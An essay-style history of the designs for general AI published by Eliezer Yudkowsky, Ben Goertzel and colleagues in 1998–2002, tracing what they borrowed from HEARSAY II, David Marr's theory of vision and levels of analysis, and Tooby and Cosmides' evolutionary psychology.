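# What the general AI designers of 1998–2002 took from cognitive science

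## The designers, their writings and the state of AI in 1998

Artificial general intelligence is today's usual name for a machine that could learn and reason across many domains, as people do. The founders of artificial intelligence (AI) had something similar in mind in the 1950s, but by the late 1990s most researchers worked on narrower programs that played chess, diagnosed diseases or sorted documents. A few people outside the mainstream still wanted a general machine, and between 1998 and 2002 they published designs for one, mostly on web pages and mailing lists. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel wrote the most. Yudkowsky was a self-taught American who was eighteen when his first design appeared. Goertzel was a mathematician who ran a software start-up based in New York. Both drew on the psychology and AI of the previous thirty years, and often changed the ideas they borrowed.

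### Five "big wins"

Yudkowsky listed in five lines what he thought AI had got right, during a debate about the singularity on the Extropians list, a mailing list for people interested in radical technological change. "Singularity" was the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's term for the creation of an intelligence greater than the human. The debate ran from 6 to 19 September 1998 (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998, *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*). Robin Hanson, an economist, held that AI advances through many small insights. If half a dozen big ones made up most of the progress, he argued, somebody could write them on one short page, and whoever understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else.

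On 10 September Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, wrote the page.

| Entry | What it was | Yudkowsky's summary, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| HEARSAY II | A speech-understanding program of the 1970s | Replace a hierarchy of procedures with many little ones that global data sets off and that change global data in turn |
| Marr's "2.5D" | David Marr's theory of how vision gets from an image to a scene | Extract low-level features from pixels, then high-level features from the low-level ones |
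| Neural nets | Programs that learn from examples | Catch a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it |
| Copycat | Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell's program for solving analogies between strings of letters | Build analogies out of smaller bonds and groups; bonds between the high-level features give the whole its coherence |
| Eurisko | Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, which searched for new ideas by rules of thumb | Rules of thumb that apply to any domain also apply to rules of thumb, and so can improve themselves |

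HEARSAY II is the least familiar of these now. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it to answer spoken requests about a collection of documents, and it had a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Speech is ambiguous at every stage. A stretch of sound may fit several syllables, the syllables may fit several words, and often only the sentence shows which word the speaker said. A program that finishes analyzing the sounds before it considers the words therefore can't use the words to work out which sounds it heard.

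The Carnegie Mellon team used a shared store of data, the blackboard, with levels running from segments of sound through syllables and words up to phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis about a particular stretch of time, such as that it contained a certain word, with a confidence rating. About a dozen separate modules, called "knowledge sources", read and changed the blackboard. Each had a condition and an action. When an entry met a module's condition, that module became a candidate to run, and a scheduler chose the most promising candidate. The chosen module's action added entries or changed their ratings, which made other modules candidates. For example, after one module posted a likely word, a grammar module could post guesses about which words might follow, and a third module could check those guesses against the sound. No module called another directly, so a programmer could add or remove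 one without rewriting the rest.

Yudkowsky's line keeps that last feature but drops two others, the levels and the scheduler. It also makes the modules too small. HEARSAY II had a few fairly large ones, and "lots of little procedures" fits Copycat better. A reader who had only the one line could not have built the system, which is more or less Hanson's point. Yudkowsky replied that a big insight can be short to state and still take years to understand. His example was general relativity, which can be stated in two sentences but rests on a large structure of science. He also cited a model by the biologist H. Allen Orr, in which adaptation uses a few mutations of large effect and many of small effect. This is weak evidence about AI, since nothing ties the sizes of useful mutations to the sizes of useful ideas. The relativity example is better, but it implies that the line is not the insight.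 An idea repeated as a slogan can lose the details that made it work, so it matters what the original was.

Hanson answered as well that Lenat himself had drawn the opposite lesson from Eurisko. Yudkowsky thought Lenat mistaken.

### What else AI offered

The list leaves out most of what an AI course covered in 1998, including expert systems, semantic nets and genetic algorithms. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules, usually hundreds or thousands of them, and chains them together to reach a diagnosis or recommendation. A semantic net represents knowledge as named tokens joined by labelled links, such as "canary", "is a", "bird". A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and produces the next generation by recombining and randomly changing the best ones. The list does include neural networks, which consist of simple units joined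 by weighted connections. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right output for its examples. The networks of 1998 were small, typically with thousands or tens of thousands of weights, while later ones have billions.

None of this had produced a general intelligence, and Yudkowsky blamed the small scale on which the field had learned to think. He wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) that its founders worked in small projects on very weak computers, and so adopted theories of mind that would let them succeed with limited resources. He expected a mind to need a great deal of original design, not just "a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge". Goertzel and his colleagues complained more about specialization. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) opened *Artificial General Intelligence* with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that the field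 had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

Goertzel built his system around a semantic net and made extensive use of evolutionary methods, both standard tools. Yudkowsky held that a semantic net could not contain common sense, and he gave evolution a minor role. He thought evolving processes might be useful inside the AI, for intuitions or as part of forming symbols, but they had to be small because evolution needs a large population. He doubted that anyone would have the computing power to run a thousand evolving AIs before somebody could build a single AI that improved itself.

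### Yudkowsky's texts

On 7 September 1998, three days before the "big wins" message, Yudkowsky (1998) offered the mailing list a temporary version of his first design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, about half complete at 210 kilobytes. It began as a reply to the philosopher Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything beyond it. The finished parts include sections on grounding, "domdules", a world-model that integrates the domdules, symbols and memory, adaptive code, self-awareness, and goals. A "domdule", short for "domain module", is a subsystem that represents and perceives one domain. On 10 September he wrote that the major gap in the design was symbol formation, or how the machine would acquire its concepts.

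The machine was a seed AI, which Yudkowsky defined on the list in November 1999 as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can create better hardware.

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*. It is more a strategy than a design, and calls for an open-source AI architecture named Aicore and an industry built around it, with 2010 as the target date. He wanted AI early because he feared that nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity would otherwise come first. The Singularity Institute, the non-profit that the plan had called for, was founded in July 2000, and Yudkowsky then marked much of the document as obsolete. He now thought that a private team might be able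 to build a seed AI with fewer resources, which he attributed to the second version of his design.

That version appeared on 18 May 2000. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the mailing list, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived". He was calmer in his notice to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization in Palo Alto, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, which said that the published sections were complete and that he expected to extend the paper considerably. His vocabulary had changed by this time. A week later, in *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained the new version to the list in terms of "sensory modalities" and insisted that the analogy between a modality for program code and the visual cortex was exact.

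Two long documents followed in 2001. *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, published in May, developed the design further. In June, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* discussed such a machine's goals and how to make them benevolent. Neither described a working program. When a reader asked Yudkowsky in June 1999 whether he had started building, he replied that he was working on a programming language in which somebody could. In August 2001, the first milestone in *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001) was still to get the parts working in isolation. The second was a single "choreographed" thought, which would run on general machinery but follow steps the programmers had arranged in advance.

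The last text of the period is Yudkowsky's book chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a draft of which he announced on 21 April 2002 (Yudkowsky 2002). It divides the mind into five levels, each built from the one below: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The chapter appeared in print only in 2007, in the volume that Goertzel and Pennachin edited (Yudkowsky 2007). The volume's working title in 2002 was *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the 2007 preface, the editors wrote that the work had previously had no name and that they were now giving it one. Contributors were thus using the phrase "artificial general intelligence" about five years before the book established it as a name.

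These texts are not equally well preserved. *The Plan to Singularity* survives as a complete mirrored copy, and *Creating Friendly AI* in a later edition by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). The finished "Levels" chapter is in the 2007 volume. For *Coding a Transhuman AI*, the outline comes from the announcement, one passage from a reader's quotation of June 1999, and much of the argument about self-improvement from *Singularity Analysis*, a companion essay in which Yudkowsky (1998) summarized and quoted the 1998 text. A complete copy may well exist. Version 2.0a is likewise known best from its announcements, Yudkowsky's explanations on the list, and the documents that succeeded it.

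Yudkowsky revised his pages in place, so even a complete copy can mislead about when a passage was written. The mirrored *Plan* is version 1.0.10, last modified in April 2001, and includes notes on events after its first publication. Its statement that Eurisko was the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI", may date from 1999 or may have been added later.

### Goertzel and his colleagues

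Goertzel had a theory of how minds work, the psynet model, before he had a company. In this model a mind is a self-organizing network of actors that recognize and create patterns in one another, and larger patterns emerge across the whole network. He developed it in research monographs, including *Chaotic Logic* (1994) and *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997). In 1994 he also tried to program a small version in Haskell, but it did nothing interesting, and he concluded that the network had to be much larger and more diverse.

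*Digital Intuition*, a manuscript of spring 2001 by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, recounts what came next. Goertzel's company, incorporated in August 1997 as Intelligenesis and later renamed Webmind, wrote the first real version of its system that year. It was a semantic net of many kinds of nodes and links, with "creative agents" that moved along the links and built new ones from the patterns they found. In late summer 1998 the programmers divided the system into modules for reasoning, language, categorization, evolutionary learning, numerical data, and feelings and motivations. By the start of 2001 all the modules were running together for the first time. The system then had millions of nodes and hundreds of interacting parameters, which made it very hard to tune, and it was too slow for most products. In April 2001 the company was filing for bankruptcy.

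Goertzel wrote this account while he was looking for money for a successor firm. Its claims of success, such as predicting financial markets, are his own, as is its forecast that a program capable of highly intelligent conversation was one to three years away. The account is more useful on the failed Haskell program and the tuning problem, because these admissions went against his interest. Only the opening chapters of *Digital Intuition* were public. The company released the full manuscript to selected people who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

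Pei Wang and Peter Voss belong to the same circle. Wang, the first paid employee of Goertzel's firm, had spent about a decade on NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, a program that draws conclusions from its own experience with limited knowledge and computing time. Voss argued in the 2007 volume for a "direct path" to general intelligence and described an engine he was building along those lines.

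### How strong is the evidence of a borrowing?

Saying that one of these designers took an idea from cognitive science is a historical claim, and the texts support some of these claims better than others.

The best evidence of influence is a designer's own statement of which idea they took and from whom. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their reasoning module was "inspired in large measure" by Wang's NARS, which leaves little to dispute. Yudkowsky was nearly as clear in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (June 1999), where he gave Marr "major kudos for pre-inventing the concept of domdules". Strictly, this credits Marr only with having the idea first, and Yudkowsky may have recognized his own idea in Marr's work afterward. But the reader he was answering had quoted a passage of the 1998 design that describes Marr's theory, so Yudkowsky knew the work by the time he published the design.

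A citation is weaker evidence of borrowing, because the designer names a work, and perhaps praises it, without saying what he used. Yudkowsky cites HEARSAY II this way in the "big wins" message. He knew of the system and admired it, but he does not say there that his own AI would have a blackboard.

Resemblance alone, however striking, is the weakest evidence of influence, because two people who have the same problem and know some of the same facts about the brain can arrive at similar designs separately. In the late summer of 1998 Goertzel's programmers split their system into specialized modules, and in the first week of September Yudkowsky published a design made of domdules. Goertzel, however, gave his own reasons for the change: the small set of nodes and agents could not do the job on the company's computers, and a human brain, too, is born with specialized wiring.

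A source that appears in a late version of a text is weak evidence of what shaped an early one. The abstract of the 2002 chapter sets general intelligence within the framework of the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, but no heading in the 1998 contents list mentions evolutionary psychology. The 1998 text may still discuss it, and in *Singularity Analysis* Yudkowsky was already arguing from evolution about the limits of human intelligence. He may have found Tooby and Cosmides later and seen their work as a better statement of something he already believed.

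## Marr's levels of analysis and the layered mind

David Marr began his career by trying to explain parts of the brain from their wiring. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum as a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million cells of one type could learn more than 200 patterns. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) explained why the theory came to disappoint him. Even if correct, it didn't help anyone program a mechanical arm. It implied that the arm would need a large, simple memory, but didn't explain why or specify what the memory should contain. In 1973 he moved to the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because he thought the best way to find out what is difficult about seeing was to try to make a machine see. He died in 1980, two years before *Vision* was published.

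A designer of general AI could take two things from Marr's book. One is a theory of sight, in which the brain builds up a description of the world in layers. The other is a thesis about method, that people can work out what a mind has to compute before they know how the brain computes it. Yudkowsky openly took the theory of sight, but it is harder to establish whether he took the thesis about method from Marr.

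### Three explanations of a cash register

Marr held that nobody fully understands an information-processing machine until they can explain it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the computational theory, which covers what the machine computes and why that computation suits the job. A cash register adds, rather than multiplies, because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase should leave its price unchanged. The order in which goods reach the cashier shouldn't matter. Paying for the goods in two piles should cost the same as paying for them together. Returning an item should cancel its cost. Marr wrote that, by a mathematical theorem, these four rules define addition.

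Marr's rules for a cash register don't quite establish that it must add. Suppose a till charged the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the prices. Order and grouping still wouldn't matter, an empty basket would still be free, and a refund would still cancel a purchase, but two one-dollar items would cost $1.26. Ruling out this till takes another rule, such as that an item adds the same amount to the bill whatever else is in the basket. The mistake doesn't undermine Marr's distinction between levels, but it shows that someone who uses his method to reason from a task to the computation it requires can leave out a constraint and still feel that only one answer was possible.

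The middle level is representation and algorithm. The till needs a way of representing numbers and a procedure for adding them, such as decimal digits and the school method of working from the right and carrying. The choice of representation makes some information easier to see and other information harder to see. Decimal notation makes it easy to see that a number is a power of ten but hard to see that it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. The bottom level is the hardware, and a child with a pencil can follow the same procedure as the till's transistors.

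Marr described the three levels as coupled "only loosely". The hardware influences the choice of algorithm, but a wide choice remains at each level. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) distinguished four "nearly independent" levels, and *Representing Visual Information* only two, one for what a system computes and why, the other for how. All the versions separate what is computed from how, and the thesis about method depends on that separation. In *Vision*, Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics.

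### From an image to a shape

Marr thought the main job of human vision was to describe the shapes and positions of things. A 1973 lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington helped persuade him. Her patients with damage to the right parietal lobe could recognize a bucket from the side, but denied that a view from above could be of a bucket. Patients with damage on the left often couldn't name an object or say what it was for, but they could show that they understood its shape, even from an odd angle. Marr concluded that vision alone can provide an object's shape, even when the viewer doesn't otherwise recognize the object.

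Sight starts from a grey-level image, an array I(x, y) of brightness values. Each value depends on the shape of the surface, how much light it reflects, the illumination and the viewpoint. Marr thought no single step could separate these factors, so he proposed a sequence of representations.

The primal sketch, the stage after the image, describes changes in the image's brightness. Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of edge detection*, found these changes with second derivatives. Suppose a row of pixels, already slightly blurred, has brightnesses 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20. The differences between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and the largest marks the edge. The differences between those differences are 2, 4, −4, −2, which change from positive to negative at the edge, between the pixels with brightness 12 and 18. This change of sign is called a zero-crossing.

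In a two-dimensional image the program blurs with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped weighting of nearby pixels, and then applies the Laplacian ∇², the sum of the second derivatives across and down the image. One filter does both:

∇²G(r) = ((r² − 2σ²) / σ⁴) · G(r), where G(r) = e^(−r²/2σ²) / (2πσ²)

Here r is the distance from the filter's centre and σ sets the amount of blur. The filter compares the brightness in a central disc, 2√2σ across, with the brightness in the ring around it. The Laplacian treats all directions alike, so the program does not need to measure change separately in each one. A small σ picks up fine detail, and a large one picks up soft shadows.

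According to *Zero Crossing Detector*, an image-processing page from the University of Edinburgh, zero-crossings also occur at places that are hard to associate with any edge. Marr dealt with this by assuming that creases, scratches, shadows and outlines each have a definite physical location. If filters of at least two neighbouring sizes give a zero-crossing at the same position and orientation, it therefore probably has a single physical cause. The program builds edges, bars, blobs and line endings from these matches, then groups them into larger items, such as a row of dots or the border between two textures.

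The next representation, the 2½-D sketch, describes the visible surfaces from the viewer's position. It records roughly how far away each patch is, how it slants, and where distance or slant changes abruptly. Several processes supply this information, including comparison of the two eyes' images and analysis of motion, shading and texture. Marr argued that these processes are largely separate modules, and his best evidence was the random-dot stereogram of perception researcher Béla Julesz. Julesz made two identical fields of random dots and shifted a central square in one of them sideways. Neither field contains a visible shape, but a person who views one with each eye sees a square floating above the background. The brain can therefore compute depth from the two images without first recognizing an object in either. Marr had less evidence for the sketch itself, and he admitted that nobody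 had yet seriously tested whether it exists in the form he proposed.

The last representation, the 3-D model, describes an object by its own axes, so the description stays the same when the viewer moves. A human figure starts as a single long axis, which divides into torso, head and limbs. The arm then divides into its segments, down to the fingers. The model locates each part relative to the larger part it belongs to. The scheme suits animals and other things with stick-like parts, but not a crumpled newspaper, which has no clear axes.

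In a 2009 foreword to a reissue of Marr's book, Marr's former student Shimon Ullman wrote that recent computer vision systems recognized objects almost entirely by their appearance from different views. He also reported evidence that higher visual areas affect the first cortical stage more than Marr had supposed. Ullman still expected that the brain uses 3-D models alongside stored views.

### "2.5D code"

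The 1998 version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* credits Marr with most of what was then "a relatively good computer model of human vision". In the same passage, Yudkowsky wrote that the layers between pixels and 3-D model extract higher and higher features in a fixed order, which takes a lot of program code. He added that these layers are not chaotic or random, and that they do not deal in high-level meanings. In June 1999 a reader quoted the passage to him and asked for more about Marr's model, and Yudkowsky answered that an AI needed "2.5D code". He thought program code was an AI's native environment, as the visible world is ours, so the AI should have intermediate descriptions between the characters of a program and its purpose.

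Yudkowsky clearly borrowed the 2½-D sketch from Marr, but he changed the idea. Marr's sketch is one stage among several between pixels and objects, and Yudkowsky used the name for the whole series. He also made the theory sound more finished than Marr did. In the imaginary conversation that closes *Vision*, Marr guessed that researchers understood 20 to 25 percent of the process. Elsewhere in the book he reported that experiments on human subjects had ruled out, as an account of the brain, his first algorithm for matching the two eyes' images.

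The more serious loss is the reason each layer works. Marr could justify passing from zero-crossings to edges because physical edges have definite locations, and his method for matching the two eyes' images relies on matter being opaque and its surfaces mostly continuous. A designer of 2.5D code would have to find similar facts about programs. Perhaps they exist, since loops and function calls are highly regular, but Yudkowsky's one-line summary of 1998 refers to low-level and high-level features and includes no such constraints. It would describe a multi-layer neural network just as well. Marr was wary of the word "feature" for a similar reason. Earlier researchers had hoped to recognize objects by collecting enough features, but he pointed out that as a handwritten 5 turns gradually into a 6, almost no single feature is necessary to either.

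### What a mind must compute

These three early passages (the 1998 summary, the design document and the 1999 reply) credit Marr with layers of extraction but not with the three levels of analysis. The first part of the 2002 chapter, on the foundations of the subject, does not mention him.

Yudkowsky reasoned much as Marr did. He did not think the first AI researchers were absurd to leave out the senses, since evolution may have used the senses for thinking only because they were already there, and a human designer might have built a separate system. He thought their mistake was never asking what job the senses do in human thought, which left them unable to look for something simpler to do it. He also remarked that knowing that neurons implement intelligence doesn't explain intelligence, just as knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms doesn't tell anyone how to build one. This resembles Marr's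 remark that nobody can understand bird flight by studying only feathers. But programmers learn to separate what a routine does from how it does it without reading any neuroscience, so Yudkowsky may not have taken the idea from Marr.

Yudkowsky may have absorbed Marr's method indirectly, through John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whose work the 2002 chapter takes as its framework. They had explicitly adopted Marr's levels in the late 1980s. On their account, natural selection shaped the mind to solve particular problems that our ancestors faced, so a careful description of such a problem can serve as Marr's top level, and the psychologist can then look for the mental procedure that solves it. Cosmides applied this to the exchange of favours. People who cooperate need to notice those who take a benefit and give nothing back, so she predicted that the mind has a procedure for detecting cheaters,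 and she tested the prediction with reasoning puzzles. This route to Yudkowsky is plausible but undocumented, and the passage he quotes from Tooby and Cosmides's 1992 essay makes another point, that evolution does not favour simple and general designs.

Marr asked why a computation suits its task, as addition suits totalling a bill. The evolutionary psychologists also asked why selection favoured the ability. A designer of AI needs an answer to Marr's question, but the evolutionary history may mislead, because evolution could only build on what it already had. Yudkowsky accepted this when he called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template".

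### Five layers of a mind

The second part of the 2002 chapter sets out Yudkowsky's own five-layer theory, which he named "deliberative general intelligence".

| Layer | In the AI | Rough human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The instructions and data from which programmers build everything else | Nerve cells and their wiring |
| Sensory modalities | Layers of feature detectors for one kind of data, which can also work in reverse to produce imagery | The visual cortex |
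| Concepts | Reusable patterns that pick things out in imagery or change it | What a person knows as "light bulb" |
| Thoughts | Temporary combinations of concepts | The idea of a triangular light bulb |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that work on a problem | The inner narrative |

Yudkowsky's layers are levels of organization, which he compared with the levels of a living body, from atoms through molecules, proteins, cells, tissues, organs and organ systems to the whole. Each level consists of pieces from the one below plus new structure that evolution added. He did not expect the higher levels to emerge by themselves once the lowest was in place.

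Marr's levels each describe the whole machine, so a till's addition is not made of its carrying procedure in the way that an organ is made of tissues. An organ cannot exist without its tissues, but a till still works if everybody forgets why it adds. Marr's questions therefore apply separately to each of Yudkowsky's layers. About a sensory modality, for instance, one can ask what it has to extract and why, what representation and procedure would do it, and what hardware could run it. The five layers are more like Marr's series of representations, from image to 3-D model, than his levels of analysis.

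### Too close to the token level

Yudkowsky used the layers to explain AI's failures. The field's most damaging mistake, he wrote, was to implement a process "too close to the token level", meaning that programmers built a high layer without the layers beneath it. His standard example is a semantic net written in the programming language Lisp. A token called "lightbulb" has no internal structure, and only its links distinguish it from any other token.

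Yudkowsky's own example shows what he thought was missing. Asked to picture a triangular light bulb without stopping to reason, he saw a glass pyramid. Its sharp edges then seemed wrong, because sharp glass cuts, and they became smooth. This took less than a second, and nobody had ever taught him a fact about pyramidal light bulbs. On his account, the concept of a light bulb brought glass into the image, and he noticed the sharp edges through the same perception he would use on real glass. A program that has only tokens would need a stored rule for this case and for each of countless others. Yudkowsky traced many of AI's failures of common sense to this problem, and he compared it to a program that stores every sum separately because its programmers don't know how to add.

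He conceded that the analogy does not prove what caused the failures, and that the light-bulb introspection was only an illustration. The failures fit his diagnosis, but too little knowledge or too little computing power could also explain them. The rule also does not hold for every task, since in 1997 a chess program beat the world champion without anything like a human player's visual grasp of the board. The argument is strongest for tasks where nobody can list the cases in advance, such as everyday reasoning about physical things.

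Marr had criticised the same Lisp structures for a different reason. Researchers treated a property list, which attaches attributes such as colour and weight to a name, as a theory of how people represent knowledge, and he objected that nobody had stated what such a list could and could not represent. Marr thought AI lacked a top-level analysis of its problems, while Yudkowsky thought its programs lacked low-level parts, and a project could make either mistake without the other.

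### Can the levels be studied apart?

In 1990 the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Terrence Sejnowski published a well-known objection to Marr's levels. They granted that one algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware, but argued that studying the hardware can still help in finding the algorithm. Countless procedures could perform any given task, and facts about neurons eliminate most of them. They also pointed out that the brain has many levels of organization, from molecules and synapses to networks and whole systems, so no single level is the "implementation" level. A network of cells, for example, implements part of a larger system and also performs a computation that its own cells implement.

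Marr claimed less than this objection supposes. He allowed that hardware influences the choice of algorithm, and he compared the predicted output of his edge filter with recordings from cells in the retina and the next relay in the visual pathway. But he denied that recordings alone could show what the cells were for. The objection does succeed against anyone who would settle the computation first and ignore the brain until afterwards, but neither Marr nor Yudkowsky worked that way. Yudkowsky argued from hardware to algorithm when he said that a person cannot reason at length about the sharp glass, because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and the reaction is too fast for a long chain of steps.

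The objection matters less for building a mind than for explaining the human one. A builder has different hardware and does not need to find the brain's procedure. The builder still has to know what that procedure achieves, and the brain is the only working example to learn it from.

Researchers have since applied Marr's levels to trained neural networks, where the gaps in knowledge are different. Researchers who train a network choose the goal of the training and can read every number in the network, but they do not know the algorithm that the training produced, which is Marr's middle level. In 2025 Alexander Ku, Declan Campbell and colleagues proposed using the levels to organize the study of large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They matched methods from cognitive science to each level.

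An earlier experiment shows what the top level can contribute. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned in 2023 that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They gave the language model GPT-4 a simple cipher to decode. It succeeded 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable one. The result supports a prediction made from the goal of the training alone, but it does not show the steps by which the model decodes. Finding a part of the network that responds to ciphers would not show them either. Marr had made the same complaint about the discovery of cells in a monkey's brain that respond to hands, which did not enable anybody to program a hand-detector.

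## Complex adaptation and the case against a single principle of intelligence

Marr's method starts from the question of what a mind computes, but it leaves open whether intelligence rests on one computation or hundreds. Yudkowsky was sure it rests on many, and his main reason came from evolutionary biology, which he drew from Tooby and Cosmides. Their 1992 essay is about human culture and contains no plan for an AI. Some of what he took from it applies poorly to machines.

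### The model that Tooby and Cosmides attacked

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, opposed a set of assumptions that they called the Standard Social Science Model. The model starts from the observation that babies are much the same everywhere, while adults in different societies think and behave very differently. On this view, inborn nature can't explain adult minds, because something constant can't explain something that varies. Babies also lack adult skills, so they must get them from the surrounding culture, which came from earlier culture. That leaves psychology to study only a general capacity to learn, which has to absorb any content equally well.

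Tooby and Cosmides agreed that babies are much the same everywhere, but thought the rest of the reasoning was bad. Babies also lack teeth, and teeth still grow without anyone teaching them. Differences between adults don't rule out a shared inborn mechanism either. Every child has the same equipment for acquiring language, and one ends up speaking English and another Kikuyu because they heard different languages.

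Tooby and Cosmides proposed the Integrated Causal Model as a replacement. It describes the human mind as a set of information-processing mechanisms that natural selection produced in ancestral environments. Many of these mechanisms specialize in one kind of problem, such as choosing a mate, acquiring language or cooperating, and have built-in structure suited to it. They generate part of the content of culture, which other people then adopt or alter and which spreads through populations under particular economic and social conditions. Tooby and Cosmides compared the mind to a program with millions of lines of code and hundreds or thousands of specialized subroutines, but allowed that it might also contain general mechanisms.

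They admitted that their sketch of the Standard Model glossed over real differences among hundreds of scholars, so it is better read as a tendency than as a doctrine anyone held in full. Their evidence for specialization came mostly from vision, including Marr's work. Seeing an object as the same colour at noon and at dusk takes elaborate machinery, because the light it reflects changes. Like Marr, they held that the visual system also has to assume regularities in the world. They expected to find similar specialization in reasoning and social life, but conceded that only perception and language had been studied in this way.

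The 2002 chapter does not use the second half of the model, which is about how culture spreads. Yudkowsky presented the Integrated Causal Model as the modern, population-genetic understanding of evolution. That understanding is decades older than the essay, and many biologists accept all of it without believing that the mind consists of specialized mechanisms.

### One complete eye in 3,125 births

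A complex functional adaptation is an evolved feature that works only when many genetically specified parts are present together. Yudkowsky explained with a simplified eye why such features are nearly universal within a species. Suppose that five independent genes produce the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that each occurs in 20 percent of the population. The chance that a newborn has all five is

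(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125.

The figure treats a gene as something a person either has or lacks, but people carry two copies of most genes. If one copy were enough to build the part, and 20 percent of all copies were the right kind, 36 percent of people would have each part. Almost everyone would still be blind, because only about one birth in 165 would produce a complete eye.

The calculation shows that eyes would be rare if the genes were rare, but explaining why nearly everyone has eyes also requires looking at how genes spread. A lens gene helps only a person who already has the other four parts. If each of those parts is present in 20 percent of people, one carrier in 625 benefits, and selection hardly favours the gene. If nearly everyone has the other parts, nearly every carrier benefits and the gene spreads. So the parts have to accumulate in sequence. A patch of light-sensitive cells is useful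 alone and becomes common, and then a change that improves the patch is useful to almost everyone. Each step has to be useful immediately, because evolution has no foresight. Tooby and Cosmides described the same path from a light-sensitive nerve ending to the modern eye, and noted that eyes have evolved independently more than 40 times.

The more genes a complex adaptation needs, the more common each one must be. If an eye needs five genes and each occurs in 99 percent of people, about 95 percent of babies are born with a complete eye. With a hundred such genes, the proportion falls to 37 percent.

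Tooby and Cosmides argued that complex mental designs must be common to the whole species because sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes in every generation. If two parents had different complex designs, their child would inherit a mixture of parts that did not fit together. They used this argument against the fear that talk of an evolved human nature encourages racism, since a design that everyone shares can't explain differences between peoples.

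The argument does not apply to genes that work independently of one another. A gene that is useful by itself, such as the one that lets some adults digest milk, can vary freely. So can the many genes that each add a little to height, because none depends on the others. Differences in intelligence between people may be additive in the same way, and the eye calculation does not show that people are born equally able. Yudkowsky called such variation a "surface froth" over a deep shared design.

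Two complex designs can also coexist in one species in special circumstances. The calculation assumes that genes are inherited independently, but genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited as a block. The ruff, a wading bird, has three types of male with different plumage and mating behaviour, and one such block determines a male's type. In the more familiar case of the two sexes, everyone has nearly all the genes for building both kinds of body, and a switch early in development selects between them. Tooby and Cosmides therefore claimed a shared basic design for every human "of a given sex".

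The argument's most important limit for AI is that a universal adaptation need not be modular. A single general learning mechanism that took five hundred genes to build would be as universal as five hundred specialized mechanisms. Yudkowsky could fairly conclude that AI researchers should study what people have in common instead of what makes one person slightly cleverer than another. He described their real subject as the complexity that separates a human from an amoeba. But much of that complexity builds livers and skeletons, so the total is a poor guide to how complicated thinking is.

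### From evolved minds to designed ones

The route from biology to a design for AI has five steps.

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence through a long series of modifications, each useful when it appeared.
2. Selection has no preference for simple, general designs, so human intelligence is probably a collection of many specialized parts.
3. The parts depend on one another, as the organs of a body do.
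4. A machine with general intelligence will also need many interdependent parts.
5. AI researchers have mostly looked for one key idea, and this is a main reason for their failures.

Yudkowsky called a mind of this kind a supersystem. He stressed that its subsystems specialize in internal functions as well as in skills for dealing with the world. He gave the example of the heart, which supplies the body with oxygen but does not itself run down prey. Losing it would kill a person, not just make them less efficient.

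The first step of the argument is ordinary biology. The second is weaker than it looks. If evolution has no preference for simplicity, nobody may assume that the mind is simple, but evidence that it is complicated still has to come from studying the mind. Yudkowsky cited the 52 distinct areas in each hemisphere of the cerebral cortex, but anatomists drew the borders of those areas from the arrangement of the cells, which doesn't settle whether the areas compute in different ways.

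The comparison with the heart is also doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists patients who have lost the ability to recognize faces, see colour or see motion, but are otherwise cognitively normal. Losing an internal function need not stop the whole system either, since people with severe damage to the hippocampus can't form new memories of events but can still hold a conversation and reason about what is in front of them. Some parts of a mind are evidently more like a finger than a heart, and a list of the brain's parts does not show which ones a machine could do without.

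The largest move is from evolved minds to designed ones, and the essay Yudkowsky borrowed from gives a reason to doubt it. He quoted a passage in which Tooby and Cosmides compare the study of organisms to reverse engineering and warn against expecting a few simple laws like those of physics. In the essay, that passage follows a contrast between organisms and machines. Human engineers can start from scratch and choose materials for the job, while evolution has to modify whatever structure is already there. The reason for expecting an untidy mind is therefore partly that no engineer designed it, which does not apply to an AI.

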